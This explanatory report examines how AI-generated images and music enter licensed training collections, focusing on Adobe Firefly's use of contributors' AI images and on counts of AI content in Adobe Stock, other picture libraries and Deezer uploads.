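# AI-generated material in licensed training data: effects on provenance claims and model quality

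## Licensed training data and what a claim of clean sourcing says

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video, and developers build them from collections of examples called training data. A new model's weights are random numbers, so its output is meaningless. The developer runs examples through the model, measures how well it does, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. After enough repetitions, the model has learned patterns that also apply to cases outside the examples. This takes a lot of data. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites one image model whose developer reported using two billion captioned pictures, and a music company's estimate that a commercial music model needs at least a million songs.

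Much training data comes from the open web. Developers often call such data "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office points out that this may mean only that the material is on the internet, whether or not anyone authorised its use. Some developers have also used pirate libraries of whole books, while others pay for permission. A licensed corpus is training data that a developer uses under contract with a party that says it holds the necessary rights. That party is often an aggregator, a company such as a stock-photo library or record label that collects works from many contributors and licenses them to others. Developers who train on licensed data tend to advertise it. A public statement about where the data came from and what permission the developer had to use it is a provenance claim. Some aggregators' collections now include works that contributors made with other companies'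 AI models, which complicates these claims.

### Why developers pay for data

Lawsuits are one reason developers license training data. Authors, news outlets and music labels have filed dozens over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The usual defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on that defence in an AI training case for the first time, and rejected it. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had trained a legal search engine on summaries from a competitor's database. The search engine did not generate new content. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges emphasised this was not a generative AI case, so the ruling leaves the larger disputes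 over generative AI open.

How a developer acquires its data can matter even where the training itself looks defensible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The trial court found the training highly transformative, which favours fair use, but the AI company Anthropic still faced liability because it had acquired hundreds of thousands of pirated books. It settled for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. A developer with a contract for each source can at least show how it got the material.

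Customers are the other reason to license training data. A business that puts an infringing picture in an advertisement may face a claim, so it wants a supplier who will take responsibility for the product. Licences for AI training are now common enough that the Copyright Alliance keeps a running list, *AI Licensing* (2025), though the Alliance represents copyright owners and publishes the list to show that a market exists. Technology companies told the Copyright Office that licensing cannot cover everything. Meta, for example, argued that nobody could locate the owners of casual writing such as internet reviews. Licensing is probably easiest where one company, such as an aggregator, already holds rights in many works.

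### The licence chain

A photographer might upload a picture of a harbour to Adobe Stock, Adobe's image library. Adobe is a convenient example because it also makes a family of generative models, Firefly, and publishes its contracts with both contributors and customers.

Under the contributor agreement that Adobe (2024) brought into force in June 2024, photographers keep ownership of their pictures and grant Adobe a perpetual, worldwide licence for a list of purposes. Most of these concern running the site and selling the pictures. The agreement does not mention AI, and the listed purpose closest to model training is "developing new features and services". The agreement also applies to works submitted under earlier versions, including pictures uploaded years before Firefly existed. Contributors cannot opt out of Firefly training, as PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe's Promises to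 Creators* (2024) reported, although Adobe pays them for it.

The agreement also contains a warranty, a contractual promise that the photographer owns the rights in the picture, or has whatever rights the licence requires, and that the picture infringes nobody else's. Under an indemnity, the photographer must cover the loss, including lawyers' fees, if someone sues Adobe or one of its customers over the harbour picture. Few individual photographers could meet the cost of a serious copyright case, so the indemnity is probably worth less than its wording suggests. The agreement lets Adobe ask for signed releases from any recognisable people in a picture, but has no similar provision for evidence of how the picture was made.

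The aggregator then licenses the material to the developer. When Adobe trains Firefly on Adobe Stock, this step takes place inside one company. Otherwise it is a contract between two companies, and the aggregator can pass on only the rights its contributors gave it. Its assurances to the developer are therefore no more reliable than the contributors' assurances to it.

Under terms in effect since April 2026, Adobe (2026) gives customers who use the finished model no warranty that an output won't infringe other people's rights. It instead offers an indemnity, but only to business customers on certain plans. Adobe will defend them against claims that an output directly infringes a copyright, trademark, publicity right or privacy right, and will pay the resulting damages. The cover is capped at US$10,000 per output or claim, and it excludes claims that arise from the customer's changes to the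 image, its combination with other material or the context of its use.

Permission passes down the chain from the photographer, while promises to pay go in both directions. These promises determine who bears the loss if a statement about the data turns out to be wrong, but they are not evidence about the data.

### Four meanings of a clean model

Companies and reviewers describe models built this way as "clean", "ethical" or "commercially safe". Adobe uses the last term for Firefly. *Dream machine* (2026), a draft on AI and the creative economy, puts three other products in the same category: an image generator that Getty Images trained on its own library, Moonvalley's video model Marey and the music tool AIODE. It acknowledges that the consent claims may not all hold up. These terms are loose enough to be used for four different claims.

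The narrowest claim is that the developer holds a licence for every item that needs one. Adobe makes this claim about Firefly, which it says is trained on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and on works whose copyright has expired. The claim covers only Adobe's own models. Adobe's applications also offer models from partners such as Runway and Google, and Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* notes that those companies have not made the same commitment.

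A claim about licences can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. One is "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a work they do not own under a licence they had no right to give. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues encountered this while assembling a large collection of openly licensed text, described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They dropped several sources because they could not be confident that the licence came from the copyright holder.

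A claim of clean sourcing can also mean, more broadly, that the people whose work went into the model agreed to it. The harbour photographer accepted a contract, but accepting a clause about new features may not amount to agreeing to train an image generator, especially for someone who uploaded the picture before such generators existed and cannot now opt out. Kandpal and colleagues similarly concede that an open licence does not show that the rights holder considered AI training. A developer can therefore hold a sound licence and still have weak evidence of consent, even for an ordinary photograph.

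"Clean" can also mean that humans made everything in the collection. iStock, which competes with Adobe's stock library, makes this claim in a marketing page, *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries*. The page says iStock's creative library contains no AI-generated imagery and warns that rivals' AI images may come from tools built on scraped data. The promise covers only the library itself. Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, found the site encouraging customers to edit its human-made photographs with AI.

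Finally, the phrase may mean that customers have protection if somebody sues. That protection is financial and doesn't depend on where the data came from, so a developer could offer the same indemnity on a model built from scraped images if it were willing to carry the cost. An Adobe executive came close to acknowledging this when, after calling Firefly completely commercially safe, they added the remark quoted in the title of Futurism's *The risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification*. Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024) describe "designed to be commercially safe" as an approach meant to reduce the risk of infringement, with licensed training data as one example and the indemnity as an addition that some customers can buy.

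### One invented image

Suppose another contributor has never been to the harbour and types a description into an image generator instead. The generator's developer trained it on millions of scraped photographs without asking the photographers, and the terms of use let users sell what they make. The contributor picks the best result, labels it as AI-generated and uploads it to a stock library that accepts such work. The library adds the image to its collection, and a developer licenses that collection to train a new model.

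The developer's claim to hold a licence for every item is true on paper, because the generator's owner allowed the contributor to sell the image and the licence then passed along the chain as it did for the photograph. The claim that the people whose work was used had agreed is false, or at best true only of the contributor, because the photographers whose harbour pictures were used to train the generator did not agree. The claim that humans made everything is false. The customers' indemnity is unchanged.

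The licence itself depends on the terms of the contributor's AI tools, which the library may never read. Adobe's contributor FAQ tells contributors to check those terms and says Adobe cannot offer guidance on other companies' licences. Adobe itself forbids anyone to train a machine-learning system on Firefly's outputs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that most commercial text-model services ban the use of their outputs to train competing models. If the generator used for the harbour image came with such a ban, the contributor may have granted a right that they did not have. The harbour image is invented, but AI-generated uploads can reach training data this way. PetaPixel reported that Adobe's bonus for Firefly training also covered them.

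Synthetic data is text, images, audio or other data that a generative model produced. The upstream model is the one that generated a contributed work, in this case the harbour generator. Upstream consent is permission from the people whose works trained that model, which the harbour image lacks. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) raises the same concern about synthetic faces for facial recognition, arguing that synthetic data separates a dataset from the people it affects and so risks circumventing their consent. Kandpal and colleagues left out text written by language models because nobody had yet established whether a person may put any licence they like on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

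### Contamination and labels

Developers also make synthetic data on purpose, often to reduce their dependence on human-made work. They then choose the upstream model, can read its licence, know how much of the corpus is synthetic and can discard poor results. Synthetic contamination is synthetic data that enters a corpus through contributors or other sources without the developer intending it. The developer may then not know which model produced the data, what that model's licence says or how much of the corpus is synthetic. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, list avoiding such contamination among the reasons developers need better records of their data, and find that no complete system for keeping those records exists.

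A library that bars AI uploads may still contain AI images. According to iStock, its competitor Shutterstock bars contributors from uploading AI images but adds to its library the pictures that customers generate with Shutterstock's own tool. A developer who licensed that library would get AI-generated images, although Shutterstock would know which tool produced them.

Adobe announced in December 2022 that Adobe Stock had begun accepting AI-generated illustrations, clearly labelled for customers (Adobe, 2022). Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* (June 2026 version) require contributors to tick a box for all content created with generative AI. These labels let a developer count the synthetic images, leave them out or limit their share. The developer still cannot tell whether the people whose work trained the image generator consented, because the box shows only that a contributor used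 generative AI, not which model.

Unlabelled AI-generated contributions cannot be filtered out by label. Some are unlabelled because the contributor ignored the rule or hoped to sell the image as a photograph, but others comply fully. Under Adobe's guidelines, a contributor must declare an AI-generated person, animal or object, but need not declare the use of AI to extend a background or retouch a distracting passer-by. Even if every contributor followed the rules, a collection would still contain some synthetic pixels in images classed as ordinary photographs.

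Synthetic work in a licensed corpus raises two questions. The first is whether the developer's provenance claim is still true, which depends on which of the four assertions the developer was making. The second is whether the model gets worse, since training on the output of earlier models can degrade later ones, an effect known as model collapse. The answers can differ. A few good AI images might make "human-made" untrue without harming the model, while enough images from a generator trained entirely with permission could degrade the model even though the consent claim remained true.

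## Case report: Adobe Firefly and the AI images in Adobe Stock

Adobe Firefly is the best-documented case of a developer advertising clean sourcing for a commercial model trained partly on contributors' AI-generated work. Because Adobe also runs the stock library that supplied much of the training data, it has described that data to both Firefly customers and library contributors, and the descriptions differ.

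### What Adobe told customers and contributors

Adobe launched Firefly as a public beta on 21 March 2023. The company said it had trained the first model on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and public-domain works, and designed it to generate images safe for commercial use (Adobe, 2023). The launch announcement did not mention AI-generated images, which Adobe Stock had accepted since December 2022.

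In June 2023, a participant in Adobe's forum replied to the company's announcement that it would accept AI-generated work and urged it to keep that work out of Firefly's training data. The participant argued that generators such as Midjourney had learned from huge numbers of copyrighted images, so training on their output went against Adobe's stated goal.

Adobe staff had already told contributors on Discord that this problem would not last. A Bloomberg investigation of 12 April 2024, available in full as The Star's *Adobe's 'ethical' Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), made their messages widely known. Raúl Cerón, who worked with the Adobe Stock community, wrote in June 2023 that the version after the beta would have a new training database, "leaving Gen AI content out of it". His wording implies that the beta's training data contained AI-generated images.

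Adobe then changed its mind. It released the commercial version on 13 September 2023 and paid a "Firefly bonus" to contributors whose work it had trained on, including people who had uploaded AI-generated images. Mat Hayward, another employee, told contributors on Discord that such imagery "enhances our dataset training model" and that Adobe had decided to include it. In the message that Bloomberg quoted, he did not explain how. In the press release for the commercial version, Adobe described the first model's training data in the same terms it had used at the launch.

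### The Bloomberg report

Bloomberg reported that Adobe had never made clear in its presentations and public posts that it had trained Firefly partly on the output of rival generators. Adobe told Bloomberg that other companies' AI tools had produced about 5% of the training images.

The 5% is Adobe's own figure, and Bloomberg did not report how the company calculated it. If Adobe counted only the images that contributors had labelled as AI-generated, the true share was higher, because some contributors do not label theirs. There is also no breakdown by generator, because contributors did not have to name the tool they used. The best evidence that the training data included Midjourney images comes from one contributor, Brian Penny, who had submitted thousands of AI-generated images, most of them made with Midjourney. He was surprised to receive the bonus, and told Bloomberg that Adobe should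 not have trained on images like his and should be more open about its methods.

Labelled AI images made up about 14% of the library when the story appeared. A year later, PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) put the share far higher, which Adobe disputes. The 5% share in Firefly's training data was lower than both figures. Adobe may have excluded some AI images, or it may have assembled the training set in 2023, when the library contained fewer of them.

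Several employees, who spoke anonymously, said that staff had disagreed about the ethics of the practice and how it looked since Firefly's early days. Some had suggested gradually ending the model's use of generated images, but one employee said there were no plans to do so.

Rachel Metz, who wrote the story, objected when people called the affair data contamination. Creative Bloq reported that she called it "a deliberate choice" by a company that was publicly contrasting itself with the makers of those same tools. Her objection is reasonable, since the images were labeled and Adobe could have filtered them out. But the images still had the main drawback of contamination, because contributors had submitted them and Adobe had no record of which model had made each one.

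### Adobe's defence

In reply to Bloomberg, an Adobe spokesperson said that every image submitted to Adobe Stock, AI-generated or not, goes through a "rigorous moderation process" to exclude trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and references to artists' names.

Other evidence suggests that the process missed a good deal. Several artists said they had found AI-generated images on Adobe Stock when they searched for their own names, according to Creative Bloq. In June 2024 the Ansel Adams Trust, which looks after the late photographer's work, complained about AI-generated images in his style that people had submitted to the library. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) reports that the Trust also criticised how Adobe handled its complaints.

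That September Adobe announced that it had tripled its moderation team and checked the existing collection against new policies, which led it to reclassify or remove more than 100,000 items. It was also introducing software to spot the use of artists' names, which it conceded was "difficult and often imperfect". Removing an image from the library does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and Adobe did not say how many of these items were AI-generated or how many it had already used to train Firefly.

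Even flawless moderation would not answer the main objection, because a moderator can spot a logo in an AI-generated image but cannot tell from the image whether the photographers whose work trained the generator agreed to that use.

Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who specialises in copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that training on AI images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, and that Adobe did not have to disclose its training data as long as it was not misleading consumers. But she thought using images from Midjourney undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. She suggested that Adobe wanted to look like the better alternative while also getting "really cheap inputs".

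The story does not give her reasons for thinking that safety was unaffected. Creative Bloq reached the same conclusion, arguing that Firefly's output is two steps away from the original copyrighted works. That distance probably reduces the risk of copying but does not eliminate it. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* notes that Midjourney has sometimes produced near-copies of its training images. If a contributor uploaded one of those and a moderator did not recognise it, Firefly could learn from what was effectively the original.

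### What Adobe asks of contributors

Adobe still accepts AI-generated images and now accepts AI-generated video too. Adobe's instructions in *Submit generative AI content*, updated in June 2026, list Firefly, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E as examples of tools that contributors might use.

Contributors must tick a box to mark work as AI-generated. If the image shows invented people or property, they must confirm in a second box that these are fictional. If it shows an identifiable real person, they must upload that person's signed release. Adobe also bars certain terms from prompts, titles and keywords, including the names of artists, real people and fictional characters, and references to works still in copyright. It allows work in an artist's style only if the artist's work is out of copyright and no other rights apply.

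The prompt rules are difficult to enforce because the instructions don't require contributors to submit their prompts. Adobe sees the finished image, its title and its keywords. A contributor could break the rules by typing a living painter's name into Midjourney, then write a neutral title and leave no obvious trace.

Adobe leaves contributors to check that a tool's licence allows commercial stock submissions and broad commercial use. It does not ask them to look specifically for a ban on AI training, although The Decoder reported that Midjourney's terms contained one. Nor does it ask what the tool was trained on. Contributors must secure rights from the company that supplied the tool, but not from the people whose pictures were used to train it.

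Contributors still do not have to name the tool they used, although Adobe could probably identify it for some images from the file's metadata. According to its general FAQ, Adobe attaches Content Credentials, metadata recording how a file was made, to certain Firefly exports. Files from other tools may carry similar metadata unless someone has removed it. Adobe's instructions to contributors do not mention checking for it.

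The missing record matters because the problems an AI-generated stock image raises depend on which generator made it. Adobe lets contributors submit images made with the commercial version of Firefly, and it can at least point to a licence for that model's training data. These images carry the same AI-generated label in the library as images from generators trained on scraped pictures. Firefly's output can also become training data for Firefly this way.

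### The claim and the practice in 2026

Adobe describes Firefly's training data to the public much as it did at launch. On its page about its approach to generative AI, Adobe repeats the claim about licensed and public-domain content and adds, "We only train on content where we have rights or permission to do so." In an undated datasheet for business customers, Adobe says it trained Firefly "solely" on licensed and copyright-expired material. Adobe does not mention on the approach page or in the general FAQ, which it updated on 10 November 2026, that some of the licensed content is AI-generated.

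On 16 September 2026, Adobe updated its contributor FAQ to announce a fourth annual Firefly bonus. According to the FAQ, Adobe calculates the payment from a contributor's photos, videos, vectors, illustrations and "Generative AI content considered for training" between June 2025 and June 2026, and from how often customers licensed that work.

"Considered for training" is weaker than "used for training", the phrase Adobe applied to AI-generated content when it announced the 2024 bonus. But in the 2026 FAQ, Adobe also describes the bonus as a payment to contributors whose content it used. Adobe is therefore very likely still training on some AI-generated contributions, although the FAQ does not establish that Adobe used any particular image or trained any particular Firefly model on such content.

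Adobe confirms in the same FAQ that contributors still cannot opt out, although at the 2023 launch it promoted a universal "Do Not Train" tag that creators could use to ask AI developers not to train on their work. Withdrawing work from the library is only a partial substitute. Under the 2024 contributor agreement, contributors must give 90 days' notice to remove more than 100 items or 10% of their work, whichever is greater, within 90 days. Licences that Adobe received before the removal remain in force. TechRadar's *Creators slam Adobe over Firefly AI training* reported that creators wanted to be able to opt out and to be notified when Adobe trained on their work, but that nobody was alleging illegality.

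Adobe's fullest public account of Firefly's data is its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a form that the European Union's AI Act requires. It covers Firefly Image Model 5, which Adobe trained on more than a billion images. The form's section on synthetic data applies only to data that the developer made itself or had others make on its behalf. Adobe reported using such images and named an internal model and Image Model 5 itself as their source. Presumably an earlier version of Image Model 5 generated some of the images that trained the final one.

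AI-generated images from contributors do not belong in that section. They are part of the licensed datasets, for which Adobe had to state only that it had licensing agreements and that the data consisted of images and video. Readers therefore learn that Adobe generated training images but not that it also licensed AI-generated images from others. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the video model it released in August 2026, has the same gap. There, Adobe does disclose another outside source of AI material by listing "vendor proprietary workflows and models" among the sources of its synthetic data, but it does not name the vendors or say what their models were trained on.

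The form's limits also affect how outsiders judge it. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the Image Model 5 summary in July 2026. AIAL's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gave the section on synthetic and other data 89% for transparency, although that section leaves out the contributed AI images. It gave the section on private data sources, where those images would fall, 17%.

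Neither summary gives the share of training images that contributors made with AI. Adobe's most recent figure in these documents is the 5% from 2024, which was for a much earlier model. The same share of Image Model 5's training images would be more than 50 million. But the share could have risen or fallen, because the library has taken in many more AI images since then and Adobe says it does not train on everything in the library.

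### The four meanings of "clean"

The claim holds formally if it means only that Adobe has a licence for everything that needs one, because Adobe can rely on the contributors' warranties. "Licensed" also covers more than stock images that Adobe paid for. Adobe also trained Image Model 5 on OpenImages, a free collection of permissively licensed pictures, and on Flickr images that were in the public domain or that their owners had dedicated to it. The Decoder called Adobe technically correct but not fully transparent, which seems fair as long as the warranties hold for the AI-generated images.

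The claim is much weaker as a statement about consent. Penny accepted Adobe's terms and received a payment, but the artists whose work trained Midjourney did neither. On its approach page, Adobe contrasts itself with companies that collect pictures from the web without permission, a practice it calls unfair to creators. This gives the impression that those artists have no connection with Firefly, but Adobe trained it on images from generators built that way. A customer who chose Firefly for the sake of those creators would have good reason to feel misled, even if every sentence on the page is literally true.

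Some of Firefly's training data was AI-generated, and Adobe does not claim otherwise. But customers could easily have assumed that humans made all of it. In its 2023 launch release, Adobe praised the "professional-grade" images in Adobe Stock, and its general FAQ still does not indicate that any of them were AI-generated.

Customers' protection is unaffected because the indemnity does not depend on where the training images came from. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Adobe (2024) was still offering the indemnity to some business customers, along with its usual description of Firefly's training data.

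### Beyond Firefly

The closest comparison is the image generator that Getty Images trained on its own library. Getty built it with the chip company Nvidia and pays contributors on a recurring basis, according to Creative Bloq. iStock, which Getty owns, advertises a ban on AI-generated images in its creative library. If that ban covers everything the generator learned from, Getty can claim that its training images were made by humans, which Adobe cannot. But a ban also makes any AI images that get through harder to find, because contributors who break it do not label their uploads. Getty would have to detect those images by other means, whereas Adobe can find most of its AI images by looking at a tick box.

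Adobe has also paid for new material. Bloomberg reported that the company had asked contributors for large batches of new photographs of specific subjects, such as bananas and flags, and the 2026 summary lists newly filmed footage from production teams working under licence. Commissioned work is easier to trace than an open library but costs more per item, which fits Tushnet's explanation of why a developer might keep the AI images.

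The Firefly case shows that a developer can knowingly train on rivals' output while advertising licensed data, and can disclose this to contributors without telling customers. It does not show how many other developers do the same. The practice became public because Adobe labelled the images, paid a bonus to the people who had made them and employed staff who were willing to talk. A developer that licenses a library from an outside aggregator may have no labels and pay no bonus, and may not know how much AI-generated material the library contains.

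## Counts: how much AI-generated material licensed collections hold

Outsiders can estimate how much of a collection came from generative models by counting the items that contributors labelled as AI-generated, or by using a detector, which is software that looks for traces of a generator. Both methods tend to undercount, because contributors do not declare everything and detectors miss work from tools they do not recognise, though detectors also occasionally flag human work. Companies also publish figures about their own collections, but the accuracy of those figures depends on the labels or detector used.

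### Adobe Stock

Adobe Stock is the easiest large library to count because anyone can filter its search results by the AI label and see the total. Robert Kneschke, who writes a blog about stock photography, has tracked the number since May 2023, when he found 8.5 million AI images, or 2.5% of the library. PetaPixel reported that by April 2025 he had found 313 million, compared with 342 million other images that contributors had taken about 20 years to upload.

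Adobe told PetaPixel that it disputed the percentage, but gave no figure of its own in the statement PetaPixel printed. Other counts fit Kneschke's well. iStock, a competitor with an interest in making the number look large, searched Adobe Stock in early January 2025 and found about 225 million AI images. Kneschke's records show Adobe accepting more than 29 million a month that winter, and adding three months at that rate to iStock's figure gives about 312 million. Shotkit's *Is AI Replacing Stock Photos* gives Kneschke's figure for May 2024 as 15%, close to the 14% Bloomberg reported a month earlier. But these counts all seem to rely on the same labels, so they would share any error in how Adobe applies or totals them.

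The most recent count comes from Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hannover who surveys the German picture market. In *Image Market*, Bauernschmitt (2026) reports totals taken from the libraries' websites on 9 March 2026. Adobe Stock showed 894.4 million results, of which 432.5 million carried the AI label. In 2025, a volunteer on Adobe's forum had put the share at about 48% in the thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated*.

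| Date | Labelled AI | Everything else | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | about 330 million | 2.5% | Kneschke, via PetaPixel |
| May 2024 | not given | not given | 15% | Kneschke, via Shotkit |
| January 2025 | 225 million | not given | over a third | iStock |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 342 million | 48% | Kneschke, via PetaPixel |
| October 2025 | about 400 million | 434 million | 48% | Volunteer in *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* |
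| March 2026 | 432.5 million | 461.9 million | 48% | Bauernschmitt |

The share has barely moved since April 2025, probably in part because Adobe began to restrict uploads. Approval had sometimes taken more than two months, and in May 2025 Adobe announced weekly submission limits (Adobe, 2025). From October 2025 to March 2026 the library gained roughly 7 million labelled AI images a month, about a quarter of the rate in early 2025.

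The column for everything else grew by only about 10 million in the two years to April 2025, then by about 120 million in the next eleven months. Higher output from photographers does not explain that jump. The most likely explanation is that the later counts include material that Kneschke left out, such as video, in which case his figures and the 2026 ones are not strictly comparable. But a large number of unlabelled AI images would also increase that column, and nobody can distinguish the two explanations using the totals alone.

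### AI images without a label

Adobe's customers have complained for some time that the label misses a lot of AI-generated material. Al Yonder (2025), in *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, described searching Adobe Stock for footage for an environmental documentary that could not use generative AI. At least three of the ten preview clips downloaded turned out to be AI-generated, and they nearly went into the final cut. In the forum thread with the 48% figure, a user wrote in April 2026 that many clearly AI-generated images and videos still got past the filter. Another described AI pictures that contributors had used software to convert into vector drawings, the editable line art that designers buy. A German contributor made the same complaint about photographs in *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025). One designer quoted in PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock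 Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* estimated that the filter was about 50% effective.

These reports show that unlabelled AI images exist in the library, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common they are. People who find nothing wrong rarely post about it. Customers also judge by eye, and can mistake a badly drawn human illustration for an AI-generated one. Even if Al Yonder's ten clips had been a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

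In March 2026, 461.9 million items in the library had no AI label, so an undercount could change the AI-generated share considerably. If one in ten of those items were AI-generated, the true share would be about 54% instead of 48%. If three in ten were, it would be about 64%.

Adobe does check uploads for AI-generated material. A forum volunteer told Al Yonder that reviewers refuse many uploads as AI-generated, including some that aren't, and block contributors who repeatedly get AI work through, but agreed that the checking could be better. Professional buyers also struggle to spot AI-generated images. In Bauernschmitt's survey of German picture editors and advertising buyers, the share whose organisation had accidentally published one rose from 18.6% to 23.6% in a year.

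### Libraries that refuse AI work

Other libraries report far less AI material, mainly because they don't accept it from contributors. Bauernschmitt found that Shutterstock classed about 9.1 million of the 542.9 million items on its site, or 1.7%, as AI-generated. If that count covers only images that customers made with Shutterstock's own tool, it leaves out any AI images that contributors uploaded against the rules.

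Depositphotos, like iStock, says it keeps AI images out. In *“AI abuse” question*, Marvel (2026) asked on the software marketplace AppSumo whether the library held any "A.I. garbage". A representative replied that Depositphotos does not accept AI-generated files and that its content team reviews submissions.

Neither company's assurance measures how much AI-generated material its library holds. That share depends on how many contributors ignore the ban and how many of them the reviewers catch. Many photographers offer the same pictures through several libraries at once, as Bauernschmitt notes, so a contributor who leaves Adobe's box unticked could easily send the same file to a library that refuses AI work. The share in such a library is probably well below Adobe Stock's, since most people usually follow the rules, but nobody outside the library can say how far below.

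Twelve small German agencies told Bauernschmitt that they held 20.7 million pictures in total, of which 3,050, or about 0.015%, were AI-generated. Nearly all of those came from a single agency. The agencies reported these figures themselves, and nine others in the survey gave none, so the figures are weak evidence about the German market as a whole. They do suggest that Adobe Stock is unusual in how much AI-generated material it holds.

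These small collections are also the hardest for developers to get. More than 90% of the agencies and photographers in the survey refuse to supply images or video for AI training, and three-quarters of the agencies expect to keep refusing. The libraries that license to developers therefore probably hold more AI material than a typical picture agency.

### Music: uploads to Deezer

For music, the best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own detector on incoming tracks since January 2025. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and they make up more than half of all deliveries on peak days. The average share over a month must be lower, but Deezer has not published it with these figures.

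AI-generated uploads to Deezer have grown fast. Deezer (2025) reported over 30,000 a day in September 2025, or 28% of new tracks. By April 2026 the share had reached 44% (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). The daily numbers and shares imply roughly how many other tracks were uploaded, about 77,000 a day in September 2025 and perhaps 90,000 on a day in mid-2026 when AI tracks made up half. AI tracks have apparently added to human uploads rather than replaced them.

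Deezer's figure comes from a detector, so unlike the counts for Adobe Stock, it doesn't depend on contributors' honesty. Spotify asks artists to disclose their use of AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*). A count based on those disclosures would probably miss many of the spammers that Deezer's detector catches.

The detector still undercounts AI-generated music. It covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so it should not count a song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers acknowledged in a report that the tool recognises only certain generators and that uploaders can get round it. Deezer says it has since improved the tool's ability to recognise generators it was not trained on. False alarms probably add little to the count, since Deezer says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one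 in 10,000 human-made tracks. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it benefits if people think the problem is large, but that alone is no reason to doubt the figures.

Deezer counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, which leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026. At 90,000 tracks a day, eight months would bring only about 22 million. The 2025 total may leave out some tracks, or Deezer may have scanned music that was already on the service. Deezer doesn't explain the difference.

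### Uploads, catalogue and listening

AI tracks make up around half of Deezer's uploads on busy days but only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer reported in June 2025 that most of the AI tracks it receives are never played. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the company attributes the low share of streams to its practice of keeping detected tracks out of automatic recommendations and editors' playlists.

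Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the plays, usually to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If the 85% rate still applied in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams. Fraud also helps explain the flood of uploads, because someone running a fraud needs many tracks with a modest number of plays each, and a generator can supply them cheaply.

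Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These subscribers brought their playlists from other services, which may not hide AI music as Deezer does. A single such track among hundreds is also enough to count a subscriber, so the 57% and the 1 to 3% can both be correct.

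AI-generated tracks make up a smaller share of Deezer's whole catalogue than of its uploads, but Deezer gives no total from which to calculate the catalogue share. That share grows slowly. If a hypothetical service held 150 million human-made tracks and took in 180,000 new ones a day, half of them AI-generated, AI tracks would make up about 15% of its catalogue after a year. Deezer's catalogue share should also fall as the company carries out its plan, announced in July 2026, to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months.

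The relevant share depends on what a developer licenses. A contract for a service's new releases would bring in something like the upload share, while a contract for its most-played songs would bring in something closer to the stream share. Deezer's figures also cover a mixture of suppliers, since Deezer (2025) says in its annual filing that its music comes from essentially all labels, distributors and aggregators in the world. Distributors that accept music from anyone probably deliver most of the AI tracks, and the major record labels very few. If so, a developer that licensed one major label's catalogue could have a share far below Deezer's.

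### Text

AI-generated material is harder to count in licensed text than in licensed pictures or music. News archives, forums and book lists seldom label every item as Adobe's tick box does, so estimates usually depend on a detector or on changes in vocabulary across many documents. It is also less clear which text counts as AI-generated. A journalist may report a story and have a chatbot tidy the prose, or a researcher may write a paper in one language and have a model translate it. Including or excluding such texts can change the estimate more than the choice of detector does.

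The gap between the AI-generated share of new material and that of the whole collection is even larger for text than for music, because many text archives are old. If a newspaper has published the same number of articles every year for a century, and a language model wrote half of those from the last four years, AI-generated articles make up only 2% of its archive. Academic publishers with long backlists are in a similar position. A forum that opened ten years ago and lets anyone post has much less old material to dilute the new, so its AI-generated share could rise quickly.

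The AI-generated share of a book collection depends on whether titles or words are counted. A self-publishing service might hold many short AI-generated titles and far fewer long human-written ones, so AI-generated material would make up a much larger share of its titles than of its words. Developers of text models care about words, because that is what the models learn from.

Web-wide estimates are a poor guide to any of these collections. The web includes many pages that exist only to attract search traffic, which few developers would pay to license, so a web-wide share is probably too high for an edited archive, though it may be about right for an open forum. A figure for licensed text comparable to Adobe Stock's 48% would require running one detector, with one definition of AI-generated text, over whole archives, which usually only the supplier and its licensees hold in full.

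### From a collection to a training set

These figures don't measure the synthetic share of a training set, because developers choose which licensed material to use. They remove duplicates and poor pictures, and may favour subjects the model handles badly. A developer that wanted 100 million images from Adobe Stock could choose only images labelled as AI-generated, or none of them.

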